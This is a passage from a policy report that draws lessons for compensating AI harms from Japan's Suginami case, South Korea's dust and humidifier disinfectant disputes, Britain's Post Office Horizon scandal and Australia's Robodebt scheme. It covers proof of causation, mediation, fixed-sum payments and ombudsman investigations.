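In the Suginami case, nobody had to name the chemical to prove cause. A public body could use the same reasoning to establish that an AI system caused a harm without explaining the system's internal workings. Suppose a lender installs a new credit model in April, and refusals among applicants who have recently moved to the country rise from 100 to 400 per 1,000, while other lenders' refusals stay the same. If the lender has no other explanation, such as a change in who applied, the body could conclude, without finding the faulty calculation, that the model caused the increase.

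With AI, an investigator can also put an application through the model again, change only the applicant's date of arrival, and see whether the answer changes. Such a test is impossible with pollution, because nobody could rerun the spring of 1996 without the waste station.

This test works only if the lender has kept the model. Companies often update their models, and a fault in last year's version may be absent from today's. The commission had no usable measurements from the first months at Suginami, and it did not let Tokyo benefit from that gap. An AI body could likewise refuse to let a firm benefit from having deleted a model. If it had a power like the commission's to secure evidence early, it could also order a firm to keep a copy before the next update.

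Group statistics cannot show which individuals the model harmed. Suppose the new model refuses everyone the old one would have refused, plus 300 more. Each of the 400 people refused then has a

300 ÷ 400 = 75%

chance of being one of the extra refusals. A body that decides what is more likely than not would find for all 400, including 100 whom the lender would have refused anyway. If refusals had risen only to 150, the chance would be 50 ÷ 150, or 33%, and everyone would lose, including the 50 people the model had harmed. The lender could settle the matter by putting each application through the old model, provided that it still had a copy.

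The Suginami residents were also neighbours, so they could compare symptoms and complain to the same council. Rejected borrowers rarely know one another, so someone with the lender's records has to look for the pattern. A chatbot that gives one person dangerous advice may leave no pattern, so the investigator would have to rely on the record of the conversation.

If the lender bought its model from one company and its data from another, the rise in refusals would not show which supplier was to blame, though the borrower could still complain about the lender alone.

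## South Korea's dust disputes and humidifier disinfectant victims

South Korea also has a national commission for environmental disputes, and most of its cases are more ordinary than the one in Suginami. Typically, neighbours of a building site want compensation for a year or two of dust. The commission charges about 200,000 won, roughly $150, to hear a claim for 100 million won, and has nine months to decide it. It can help the parties settle, propose terms or adjudicate. In 2021 it adjudicated 270 of its 290 cases.

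### What decides a dust dispute

Jeong-Ho Park (2023), in *Dispute Mediation Cases and Suggestions for Calculating Compensation for Dust Damage*, analysed 82 dust disputes from the commission's casebooks for 2017 to 2021, 76 of which involved dust from construction sites. The commission awarded compensation for dust in 27 cases (33%). It used scientific techniques, such as measuring the dust or modelling its spread, to judge whether the dust had probably caused harm in only five cases.

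The commission based most of the awards on simpler evidence. It looked at whether the authorities had already penalised the builder over dust, and at the neighbours' own videos and photographs. It has a formula for dust damages based on concentration and duration, but it usually just added 5% to 20% to the award for noise. Park points out that people beside a dusty but quiet site may therefore get little or nothing.

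Scientific evidence did not always help the applicants. A car wash owner claimed 30.3 million won for lost business. The commission used an electron microscope and an air pollution model to link some of the loss to a building site, and awarded 1.3 million won. In an older case, 122 people complained about roughly 40 years of dust from a coal power station and its trains. Microscope analysis found coal and ash in their samples, but the commission rejected the claim because it judged the dust to be within tolerable limits.

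*Content Analysis of Main National Environmental Dispute Cases from Five Recent Years* (Park and Yang, 2016) covers 337 disputes of all kinds from 2010 to 2014. Applicants won something in 75% of them, though on average they received only 15% of what they had claimed. The 75% rate is not directly comparable with the 33% for dust, because an applicant who loses on dust may still win on noise. The casebooks also contain only selected cases.

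Applicants won 85% of disputes over blocked sunlight but only 47% of those over water pollution. Park and Yang explain that the commission has software to calculate how much light a building blocks, while water pollution is hard to trace to its source. Applicants also won more often when the authorities had penalised the other side (81%) than when they had not (61%).

Someone complaining about an algorithm has no physical evidence to photograph, and often no regulator has inspected the system. But rerunning a disputed loan application with one detail changed could become as routine as using the sunlight software, and would cost little even in a small case.

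### A lighter burden of proof

Under Article 9 of South Korea's environmental damage relief law, a court presumes that a facility caused the damage if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it did. The court considers how the facility operates, what it emits, the weather, and when and where the damage occurred. The operator can rebut the presumption by proving another cause, or by proving that it obeyed the law and its permits and tried to prevent harm.

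Asia Economy, a South Korean newspaper, reported in January 2024 that the Supreme Court had ruled for the first time on how much a victim must prove under this law. In June 2016 hydrofluoric acid leaked from a chemical factory in Geumsan, and 19 people sued over headaches and breathing problems. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, partly because the wind was blowing away from the village and urine tests found no acid. The appeal court answered that the body clears most of the acid within a day, and that the gas had probably spread through the air and then settled.

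The Supreme Court agreed. Its earlier case law required victims to prove that the pollutant had reached them, but they can now rely on indirect facts that make this substantially likely. Even with this easier standard of proof, each plaintiff waited more than seven years after the leak to receive 7 million won, about $5,000.

A similar presumption would help people harmed by AI, but copying the operator's second defence would be risky. A lender could escape liability by showing that it had followed the rules on testing models, even if its model caused a wrongful refusal. Compliance would be easy to show where there are few specific rules.

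A March 2024 law, which the Ministry of Climate, Energy and Environment (2024) administers, puts dispute resolution and damage relief under one commission. The commission can investigate health damage when someone petitions for it or when its chair decides to. Because these investigations are separate from the dispute procedures, they may offer some of the benefits of Japan's findings on cause alone. The commission can also start mediation itself. In disputes that affect many people, representatives can apply on behalf of a group, and others can ask to join after a public announcement. The commission oversees how the group divides the money.

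### The disinfectants and the relief fund

South Korea's worst consumer product disaster required its own law. Between 2001 and 2011, companies sold disinfectants for humidifier water, and the humidifiers released the chemicals into the air as mist. In April 2011, a Seoul hospital reported a rise in pregnant patients with severe pneumonia of unknown cause, according to Asia Economy's *"The Government Also Bears Liability"*. That August the authorities linked the disinfectants to lung damage, and in November they ordered a recall. The news magazine Hankyoreh 21 (2026) reports estimates that 8.94 million people were exposed and 950,000 suffered health problems as a result.

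Parliament passed a special relief law in 2017 because many victims could not prove in court that they had used a humidifier disinfectant or that it had made them ill. Taehyun Park describes the two kinds of support the law created in *The Problems of Administrative Relief of Humidifier Disinfectant Injuries and Its Reform* (2019).

| | State-funded benefit | Company-funded account |
|---|---|---|
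| Required link to the disinfectant | Substantial causation | Association |
| Main conditions covered in 2019 | Lung disease with strong clinical evidence, harm to unborn children, asthma | Lung disease with weaker evidence, pneumonia, other lung conditions |
| Recipients in July 2019 | 835 | 2,144 |

By 26 July 2019 people had reported 1,422 deaths, and the state had recognised 219 of the dead for relief. Officials were still deciding a fourth round of applications, which included 1,181 of the reported deaths.

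Park blames the delay mainly on the standard of proof. The committee that assessed claims wanted to know how the chemicals caused each disease, and which clinical signs distinguished those cases from cases of the same disease with other causes. Pneumonia and asthma have many causes and rarely produce such signs. The state also planned to recover its payments from the companies, and Park suspects that the committee therefore approved only claims that seemed likely to succeed in court. People paid from the company account had to prove causation themselves if they sued for full damages.

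Park proposed that officials first list the diseases that research associates with the disinfectants. If someone had used a disinfectant and later developed a listed disease, officials would then presume that the disinfectant caused it, unless another cause fully explained the illness.

Ruling out other causes can also strengthen an individual claim. Park notes that some American courts accept group statistics as proof when exposure more than doubles the rate of a disease, but that a smaller increase may be enough if the victim can exclude another common cause. The same reasoning could help a borrower. When a new credit model raises refusals from 100 to 150 per 1,000 applicants, the group figures alone are not enough. But suppose that 60 of the original 100 had missed loan payments, and that the lender already refused everyone who had. An applicant with a clean record is then one of 90 refused,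 50 of them because of the new model. Her chance of being one of those 50 is

50 ÷ 90 = 56%,

which is more than half, so she should win.

The state later recognised more diseases, including lung cancer. The number of people eligible for relief rose from 2,791 across both funds in July 2019 to 5,417 in November 2023, according to Asia Economy's *649 Additional Victims Compensated for Humidifier Disinfectant Damage*. The newspaper Edaily (2026) reported that it reached 6,037 in June 2026. That month, officials also resumed recognising mothers who had suffered miscarriages or stillbirths (Park Seyong, 2026, *Recognition of Victims Resumes for Mothers Who Suffered Miscarriage or Stillbirth*).

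By August 2026 the state had recognised 1,422 of 1,958 reported deaths. This is a great improvement, but the 6,037 people eligible for relief are fewer than 1% of the estimated 950,000 who suffered harm. Many of the rest may never have connected their illness with a product they stopped using years ago.

### The mediation that failed

In October 2021 a private committee began trying to negotiate a settlement between the victims and the companies. Its final proposal would have cost the companies between 779.5 billion and 924 billion won, then roughly $630 million to $750 million. According to Gong's *Humidifier Disinfectant Disaster Coordination Committee*, the committee said in April 2022 that Aekyung and Oxy, the Korean arm of Britain's Reckitt Benckiser, had rejected the proposal. The committee could not make them pay. It planned more talks, but without a settlement the victims would have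 to rely on the special law.

The division of costs was probably part of the problem. Companies that sold finished products, such as Oxy and Aekyung, had long argued that the suppliers of the raw chemicals should pay more (Lee, 2026, *Student victims of humidifier disinfectant disaster to get school priority placement*). The companies are still fighting over costs. In September 2026, Aekyung and SK Chemicals began arguing in court over 34.3 billion won in legal expenses, Edaily reported.

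The companies were also hard to treat as one group because their products contained different chemicals. Courts convicted people from Oxy and two retailers, and those convictions became final in 2018. But in December 2024 the Supreme Court overturned the convictions of the former heads of SK Chemicals and Aekyung and sent the case back. It held that the lower court was wrong to treat makers of products with different ingredients as joint offenders.

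A single large company can make a voluntary settlement fail by refusing to join. Suppose a lender, a data supplier and an AI developer discuss paying £10 million to people who were refused credit because of a faulty model, and a mediator proposes that the developer pay half. If the developer walks out, the other two must double their payments or the victims must accept half as much. The lender and the data supplier also have less reason to sign, because they would be paying while the developer waited to see whether anyone sued. A regulator could avoid this with a rule like Britain's for scam refunds, requiring the lender to pay the victims first and recover the developer's share later.

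### The state steps in

In February 2024 a court ruled for the first time that the state was also liable to disinfectant victims. A year later the environment minister apologised and promised to revive the settlement talks (Asia Economy). In December 2025 the government announced that the state would lead the compensation and that it planned to abolish the long-term time limit on claims (Asia Economy, *Humidifier Disinfectant Classified as a 'Disaster'*). Parliament passed the necessary law in March 2026, making the state and the companies jointly responsible (Asia Economy, *Transition from "Relief" to "Compensation" for Humidifier Disinfectant Victims*).

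The new system began on 8 October 2026. Victims apply without suing anyone, and a committee under the prime minister decides whether they qualify and how much they receive. Victims can ask the committee to reconsider. The June draft of the detailed rules provided payments for medical costs, lost income, disability and consolation, with separate payments for bereaved families.

Fifteen companies, including Oxy, Aekyung and SK Chemicals, signed an agreement on paying their contributions, according to Lee's October report in the Herald Business. The draft rules raised the raw material suppliers' share from 25% to 45%. They also added a surcharge of 0.1% a day to late payments, which comes to 10 million won a day on an unpaid 10 billion won. But the government had not fixed each company's contribution when the system opened, and the climate minister warned that disputes between companies must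 not hold up compensation, the news agency Newspim reported.

Some victims told the government in August that its rules neglected the education and careers lost by people exposed as children, according to Edaily. A victims' alliance also wants a second official inquiry and says the new law still defines victims and compensation too narrowly. The minister has refused an inquiry, saying the courts have already established who was responsible. Choi Ye-yong, a campaigner who helped lead the first inquiry, is also cautious about a second. Choi told Hankyoreh 21 that the first inquiry's focus on prosecution had made officials defensive and more inclined to hide facts, and that parliamentary hearings might work better.

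### Why victims cannot safely settle for good

A company that pays a large settlement usually wants it to rule out further claims by the same people. Agreeing to this is a serious risk for victims whose illness is still developing. In August 2026, 15 years after the recall, victims' alliance leader Seo Young-cheol died after a lung collapsed. The Korea Times' *Toxic humidifier survivors face daily struggles, discrimination* (2026) reports that people exposed as children are now having trouble with military service as they reach adulthood. Nobody could have accurately estimated compensation for those problems when they were six.

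The new system deals with this by letting victims choose between a lump sum that covers everything and compensation for their other losses now, with treatment costs paid as they arise. The second option protects people whose health gets worse, but it leaves the state and the companies unsure how much they will owe. A voluntary mediator would struggle to persuade a company to accept such terms, because the company could refuse.

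For many AI harms, a final settlement is much safer. An energy customer who gets back the £40 she was overcharged has recovered her loss, so she can give up any further claim over it. But a teenager who becomes ill after months of conversations with a chatbot may not know for years how much treatment she will need, so any settlement should leave her claim for future treatment open.

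## The mediation scheme for sub-postmasters accused by Horizon software

In Britain, the Post Office itself set up a mediation scheme for people who said its Horizon computer system had falsely shown money missing from their branches. Many of them were right, but the scheme closed in 2015 without establishing this. Horizon was accounting software, not AI, but the case is relevant because the Post Office blamed people on the evidence of a computer system they could not inspect.

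### How Horizon made people appear to owe money

Sub-postmasters are self-employed people who run local branches under a contract with the state-owned Post Office. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, software supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters regularly counted their cash and stock, and if they held less than Horizon's total, the branch had a shortfall.

Suppose a customer deposits £1,000 in cash and a bug makes Horizon record the deposit twice. The till gains £1,000 but Horizon records £2,000, so the branch appears to be £1,000 short. The sub-postmaster can recount the cash but can't examine the software.

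The usual contract made sub-postmasters liable for losses that they caused through carelessness or error, so the Post Office should have had to show that money was actually missing and that the sub-postmaster was at fault. Instead, it treated Horizon's figure as proof of both and demanded repayment. Sub-postmasters could avoid paying only by proving that the software was wrong, which reversed the burden of proof.

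Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, chairs the public inquiry into the scandal. In the first volume of its report, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could show false losses. Some Post Office employees, including senior ones, also knew or should have known. But the Post Office maintained that Horizon's data was always accurate and used it to prosecute people in England and Wales until 2013. Across the United Kingdom, courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office held many thousands liable for losses that did not exist.

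### From application to mediation

In 2012, after MPs took up the complaints, the Post Office hired Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants. Second Sight's interim report of July 2013 described two defects that had produced wrong balances at 76 branches, but found no system-wide fault. The next month the Post Office opened the Initial Complaint Review and Mediation Scheme, after consulting MPs, Second Sight and the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance, a campaign group led by the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates.

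Sir Anthony Hooper, a former Court of Appeal judge, chaired the working group that oversaw the scheme. The other attendees at one meeting were two people from the Alliance, two from Second Sight, four from the Post Office and one of its outside lawyers, according to minutes in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Initial Complaint and Mediation Scheme Working Group* (2014).

A case was meant to go through five steps:

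1. The applicant described the problem in a questionnaire.
2. The Post Office investigated and wrote a report.
3. Second Sight reviewed the case and wrote a report of its own.
4. The working group decided whether to recommend mediation.
5. If both sides agreed, the case went to mediation.

The second step gave the Post Office, the subject of the complaint, the job of establishing the facts. Second Sight could challenge the Post Office's account, but only with the records it could obtain.

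The scheme received 150 applications. The Post Office resolved ten of them before they entered the scheme, and 136 went forward. In December 2014 the scheme's chair told the responsible minister that neither he nor the Alliance had access to information on how many cases mediation had resolved (Hooper, 2014, *Letter from Sir Anthony Hooper to Jo Swinson*). CEDR, which arranged the mediations, had agreed to give a first update once it had mediated 15 cases, so after 16 months probably fewer than 15 applicants had met a mediator. Mediation is normally confidential, but here confidentiality also prevented the chair from judging whether the scheme worked.

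### What defeated the mediation

The Post Office set up the scheme "on the basis that there were no systemic problems with Horizon", according to its internal paper of April 2014. If that was true, a shortfall had to come from a mistake or theft, and the two sides could discuss little except training and support. The Post Office took the same position in its own report on the scheme, where it admitted only that it could have supported sub-postmasters better.

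The Post Office could cite Second Sight's interim findings, but they did not justify so much confidence. A bug that is not system-wide, and appears at only a few branches on a few days, can still bankrupt the people who run those branches.

Applicants could not test the Post Office's claim because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical records. In February 2015 Ian Henderson of Second Sight told a Commons committee that the Post Office had refused to hand over complete prosecution files. The High Court later found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's data without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which an applicant had no way to discover from her own terminal.

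The Post Office also resisted mediating with people who had been convicted. When MPs debated the scheme in December 2014, the minister, Jo Swinson, said anyone could apply, even someone who had pleaded guilty (Parallel Parliament's *Post Office Mediation Scheme Debate* (2014)). James Arbuthnot, an MP who had helped negotiate the scheme, said he would never have agreed to one that excluded such people. He accused the Post Office of arguing in the working group to keep some of the issues Second Sight had identified out of mediation (Parallel Parliament's *Post Office Mediation Scheme*).

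Swinson replied that the Post Office had refused mediation in only two cases. That figure appears to include only refusals made after the working group had recommended mediation, so her reply would not address Arbuthnot's complaint about how the Post Office argued within the group.

The Post Office excluded convicted applicants, reasoning correctly that only a court could overturn a conviction. But mediation could still have uncovered evidence for an appeal, and the exclusion shut out many of the people whom Horizon had harmed most.

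On 10 March 2015 the Post Office closed the working group. It said it had finished its investigations and would offer mediation in the remaining cases, except those a court had already decided. Its letter to Hooper, *Initial Complaint Review and Mediation Scheme* (2015), also noted that the Alliance had stopped taking a full part in decisions and had registered a standing vote to mediate every case. The internal paper had raised concerns about the scheme's cost, its slow progress and Second Sight's capacity.

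These difficulties were real, but Computer Weekly's *Post Office ends working group for IT system investigation* reported that Second Sight was due to deliver its second report the next day. The Post Office denied suppressing the report. Whatever the motive, the closure removed the independent chair just as the group was about to discuss problems common to many cases.

Even a more skilful mediator could not have repaired this scheme, because mediators have no power to order disclosure. An ombudsman can demand records, although Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman had mixed success with that power in the Robodebt welfare debt scheme. A lender that used a model to refuse people credit could offer them similarly one-sided mediation by writing the investigation reports itself and keeping the model secret. An independent expert would first need access to the model and to other applicants' results.

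### What the litigation won and what it cost

About 555 claimants sued the Post Office together. A judge could order disclosure, and experts for both sides examined Fujitsu's records of known errors. In 2019 Mr Justice Fraser accepted the claimants' main arguments in two judgments, one about the contract and one about Horizon's reliability.

The Post Office settled that December for £57.75 million. Asian Trader's *Horizon scandal redress schemes near closure* says the parties described the settlement at the time as full and final. Most of the money went to the lawyers and the investors who had funded the claimants' case. Estimates of what remained for the claimants are usually around £12 million, or a little over £20,000 each. The litigation established the facts that mediation had missed, but it left the claimants with payments that the inquiry called "but a fraction" of their losses.

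### The compensation schemes

The settlement required the Post Office to compensate sub-postmasters who had not sued. Later schemes covered the litigants and people whose convictions had been overturned. After a television drama about the scandal caused a public outcry, Parliament passed a law in 2024 that quashed hundreds more convictions. The table uses figures from *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026).

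| Scheme | Who can claim | Fixed sum | Claims settled | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Shortfall Scheme | Sub-postmasters who did not sue | £75,000 | 12,260 of 14,609 | £1,026 million |
| Group Litigation Order scheme | Litigants without convictions | £75,000 | 457 of 486 | £235 million |
| Horizon Convictions Redress Scheme | People with quashed convictions | £600,000 | 505 of 535 | £319 million |

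An appeals process and an earlier convictions scheme bring the total to £1,666 million. By late October it had passed £1.7 billion, according to *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026).

The shortfall scheme opened in May 2020. The Post Office expected a few hundred claims but received about 2,500 by that November, and could not make offers until the government agreed in March 2021 to fund them. The Post Office ran this scheme too. A law firm assessed most claims, and panels of independent experts then recommended what to offer. The panels generally accepted a claimant's account unless other evidence contradicted it, because many people no longer had their records. The Post Office paid claims of up to £8,000 without investigating whether the shortfall had existed.

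A claimant who rejected an offer could attend two meetings, then mediation, then arbitration or a small claims court. By the end of May 2024, claimants had attended 176 first meetings, and 53 of those claimants had accepted an offer. Only five mediations had succeeded. Nobody had gone to arbitration, perhaps because claimants might have had to pay half of the arbitrator's fee and all of their own legal costs.

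About 84% of the people who received offers by July 2024 accepted them, but in a survey for the inquiry, 59% of those who had accepted were dissatisfied with the amount. Some may have accepted because they were too tired or too short of money to continue. Claimants with lawyers received higher offers on average, and when people rejected a first offer, the next was sometimes more than £100,000 higher. A director of the Post Office told the inquiry that its law firm took a "legalistic" approach. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, puts more of the blame on the Post Office itself.

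### A fixed sum or an individual assessment

In 2024 the government began offering £75,000 to anyone who qualified for the shortfall or litigation schemes, without valuing the person's loss. Claimants could instead ask for an assessment and might receive more or less. People who had already settled for less than £75,000 received the difference.

The fixed sum made payment much faster. In November 2024, about half of the people who had claimed under the litigation scheme had chosen the fixed sum, and nearly all of them had been paid. Of those who chose assessment, no more than about a third had accepted a first offer and been paid. Fixed sums can also be cheaper to administer. At the time of the inquiry's report, everyone who had made a full claim under the later convictions scheme had taken the fixed £600,000. The government's legal costs were 1% of payments in that scheme, compared with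 26% in the earlier one, according to *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026). This comparison overstates the saving from fixed sums, because the earlier scheme also paid for lawyers to work out what such claims were worth.

If three people lost £10,000, £75,000 and £300,000, a fixed sum of £75,000 would overpay the first by £65,000, be right for the second and leave the third £225,000 short. Many real claimants probably resembled the first. The Post Office wrote to more than 18,000 current and former sub-postmasters in late 2024, and thousands applied. Williams doubted that so many people would have waited four years to claim if they had lost anything like £75,000. He feared that paying them would make officials less generous to people with large losses.

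Those people still need individual assessment. By July 2026, 158 members of the litigation scheme had taken the fixed sum of £75,000, at a cost of at most £12 million. The other 334 eligible members had therefore received an average of about £670,000 each. A few very large awards may have raised that average, but £75,000 would have been far too little for many of these members.

Assessment was also risky, because a claimant who chose it could not go back to the fixed sum. Someone who turned down £75,000 might end up with £60,000. The shortfall scheme did not fund legal advice on the choice, although the convictions scheme paid up to £30,000 for it. Williams called this "unconscionable". He recommended paying for advice and letting claimants take the fixed sum until three months after their first assessed offer.

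In October 2025 the government accepted all but one of the Horizon Inquiry's 18 recommendations on redress, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 13th October 2025* (2025). It also promised an appeal route for people who had already taken the fixed sum in the shortfall scheme (*Government responds to Horizon Inquiry report recommendations*).

An AI scheme could copy the revised choice, but it should set the fixed sum closer to a typical loss, which would be easier to estimate after assessing a sample of claims. Taxpayers funded the Horizon payments, whereas a private company would probably challenge a sum far above most claimants' losses, as lenders challenged the motor finance scheme.

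In June 2026 Fujitsu, which developed Horizon, had still not said how much it would contribute or when, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* (2026). The government was right to pay victims without waiting for Fujitsu, but it had no rule setting the company's share in advance, like the one that splits scam refunds between companies.

Williams also recommended a permanent public body to design and run compensation schemes for people whom public bodies have wronged. Such a body could have run the shortfall scheme from the start, instead of the Post Office. The government has said only that it will look at the idea, subject to further review.

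## The Commonwealth Ombudsman and Australia's Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to demand repayments from people who had received welfare benefits. As with Horizon, officials treated a computer's figure as proof of a debt and left people to disprove it. But Australians could complain to an independent ombudsman, who began investigating in January 2017, months after the full rollout. Even so, the government kept raising unlawful debts until November 2019.

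### How averaging created false debts

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each payment on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office's figures came from employers and often covered a whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the Department of Human Services spread a person's annual pay evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what she had reported. If the averaged figure was higher, the department asked her to explain the difference and demanded money back if she could not.

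Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. To keep the sums simple, the benefit in this example is A$500 a fortnight, and anyone earning A$1,000 gets nothing.

| Each fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Next 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging shows | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she correctly received | A$0 | A$500 |
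| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$500 |

She reported everything honestly and owes nothing, but the system calculates a debt of 13 × A$500 = A$6,500. The department could also add a 10% recovery fee, which would bring the demand to A$7,150.

Averaging works for people with steady pay, and officials had long used it occasionally, usually when the recipient agreed. The new system used it on a far larger scale. In the Ombudsman's report on the scheme, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, Glenn (2017) explained that staff had previously investigated about 20,000 suspicious cases a year and could require employers to supply pay records. The department now planned 783,000 reviews in a year. It stopped asking employers for records and expected recipients to find them themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years before.

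The department had reason to expect bad results. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes an internal 2014 analysis in which just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from those staff calculated by hand. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of people did not respond, so they supplied no pay records to correct the average.

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). It collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them.

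### What the Ombudsman investigated in 2017

The Commonwealth Ombudsman handles complaints about national government departments and can also open investigations on its own initiative. The Ombudsman Act allows the office to obtain documents, question witnesses, enter premises, refer questions to a tribunal and report to Parliament (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). But the office can only recommend changes, so it could not order the department to suspend Robodebt or refund anyone.

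The Ombudsman's office received 331 complaints about the automated debts between November 2016 and March 2017, according to the Parliament of Australia. The department had sent automated debt notices to 126,571 people in 2016, or roughly 380 people for every complaint. Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, used the complaints as evidence of how the whole system worked. Only settling them would have left out nearly everyone who had received a notice.

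Glenn found that the department's first letters left out the phone number of the team handling these debts. He also found that many people did not realise the system would average their income if they failed to enter it fortnight by fortnight. He recommended that the department explain averaging clearly, help people get old pay records, give vulnerable people more support, review some of the recovery fees and evaluate the system before expanding it. The department accepted all eight recommendations, and it had already stopped automatically charging the fee to people who replied.

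Glenn was much less critical of the debts themselves. He called them "accurate, based on the information which is available" to the department when it made its decision. By that definition, the A$6,500 demand in the example is accurate, because the department knew only the woman's annual pay. Glenn acknowledged that averaging could overstate a debt when someone's income varied, but treated this mainly as a reason to help people supply better information.

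Glenn also rejected the claim that the system had a 20% error rate. That figure was the share of cases in which the department contacted someone and then found no debt, and he pointed out that the old manual process had produced a similar share. He was right that asking a question is not an error, but the figure left out people who owed less than the department demanded, and people who never replied and received a false debt. Glenn could have checked accuracy directly by comparing the averaged debts in a few hundred finished cases with employers' records.

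### Why the Ombudsman did not settle whether the scheme was lawful

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare law. Its lawyers had advised in 2014 that debts based on averaging might not comply with the legislation. A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, later established what happened to that advice when the Ombudsman began asking questions.

- On 16 January 2017, Social Services officials met the Ombudsman's staff and did not mention the advice.
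- Social Services then obtained new advice from one of the same lawyers, which defended averaging as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that this advice was wrong and that pressure from a colleague had influenced it.
- On 19 February the Ombudsman's staff asked for any legal advice on averaging. Social Services at first held back the 2014 advice.
- Human Services, meanwhile, had given the Ombudsman a 2015 memo to the minister that mentioned a need for new legislation. The Ombudsman's staff asked Social Services about it.
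- On 1 March Social Services sent both pieces of advice. It explained that Human Services had changed its plans to deal with the earlier legal concerns, which was false.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded in March 2026 that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It did not refer her for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence. It cleared two other officials of corrupt conduct, although the Royal Commission had also made adverse findings about their dealings with the Ombudsman. The Royal Commission's conclusions about individuals should therefore be read with some care, but both inquiries found that at least one senior official had been dishonest with the Ombudsman.

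In a statement titled *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023), the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office said that officials had withheld documents and had not acted in good faith. It said this had made it harder for the office to judge whether the scheme was fair, reasonable and lawful.

This only partly excuses the office. By 1 March it had two conflicting pieces of legal advice and a memo that mentioned new legislation, so it could see that the law was in doubt. InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reports that Glenn testified he had doubts and should have referred the matter to a tribunal. A draft of his report raised questions about legality, but the published version left them out. The office relied heavily on a letter from the head of Social Services, who asserted without checking that the scheme complied with the law.

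The Royal Commission criticised the Ombudsman's office for failing to obtain its own legal advice, refer the question or publish its doubts. It also thought the office should have used its compulsory powers when documents were obviously missing. Officials at Human Services had come to see the report's content as negotiable, and nobody at the Ombudsman's office corrected them.

The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that the Ombudsman's investigation "did more harm than good". The scheme's defenders could answer critics by pointing to the Ombudsman's report, and both departments cited it. In 2026, even the National Anti-Corruption Commission still wrote that the Ombudsman had determined the scheme to be consistent with legislative requirements, although the Royal Commission had found that the office failed to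 examine its legality. An ombudsman who cannot settle a legal question should at least tell the public that it remains open.

The office made a similar mistake two years later. Glenn's successor, Michael Manthorpe, drafted a section on legality for a follow-up report. The head of Human Services objected, citing an ongoing court case, and told Manthorpe that the legal position was "not uncertain". Manthorpe removed the section on 13 March 2019. Two weeks later the department received draft legal advice that the woman suing it had good prospects of winning, but it did not tell him. In the published report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) praised "significant progress" on the 2017 recommendations.

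### A tribunal ruling that helped one person

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled on 8 March 2017, a month before Glenn published his report, that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, made the ruling and ordered the department to recalculate one person's debt from fortnightly pay records, which it had the power to obtain.

The department's lawyers found no legal error in the ruling and did not appeal, but the department kept averaging other people's incomes. It did not tell other tribunal members about the ruling, and the tribunal did not publish first-level welfare decisions, so people who later challenged debts had no way of finding it. The Ombudsman's office seems not to have known about the ruling either.

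The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch had not read the decision. She said that even a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions made each year. That is about 33 per person. The department had already compiled summaries of the cases about automated debts.

A tribunal is well suited to settling what the law requires, but this one could order a remedy only for the person who brought the case. The Ombudsman could examine the whole scheme but left the law unsettled. Publishing the tribunal's ruling and sending it to the Ombudsman would have cost almost nothing, and might have been enough to bring the tribunal's legal reasoning into the Ombudsman's examination of the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's replacement publish first-level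 decisions that involve significant points of welfare law. The same rule would be useful for decisions on complaints about AI.

### What the courts recovered

In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and within days the department recalculated it. Deanna Amato brought a second case in June. The government tried to avoid a ruling on income averaging in both cases. In September its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, advised that averaging did not comply with the law. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone, and a class action began the same day.

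Barnold Law (2021), a legal blog that reproduces a later Ombudsman report, dates the court orders in Amato's favour to 27 November 2019 and the government's promise of refunds to May 2020. The government made that promise while the class action was still under way, so a judgment in that case cannot have led to the refunds. The table combines the Federal Court's figures with those in *New robodebt class action settlement*, a page from Services Australia, the agency that replaced Human Services.

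| What the government gave up or agreed to pay | Sum |
|---|---|
| Refunds of money it had collected | about A$751 million |
| Cancellation of debts that people had not yet paid | about A$1 billion |
| First class action settlement, approved in 2021 | A$112 million |
| Second settlement, compensation | A$475 million |
| Second settlement, claimants' legal costs | A$13.5 million |
| Second settlement, administration | up to A$60 million |

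The first settlement, of A$112 million including legal costs, mainly paid interest on money the government had wrongly held, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The settlement did little for people who had gone without food or suffered severe distress. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the scheme pursued them.

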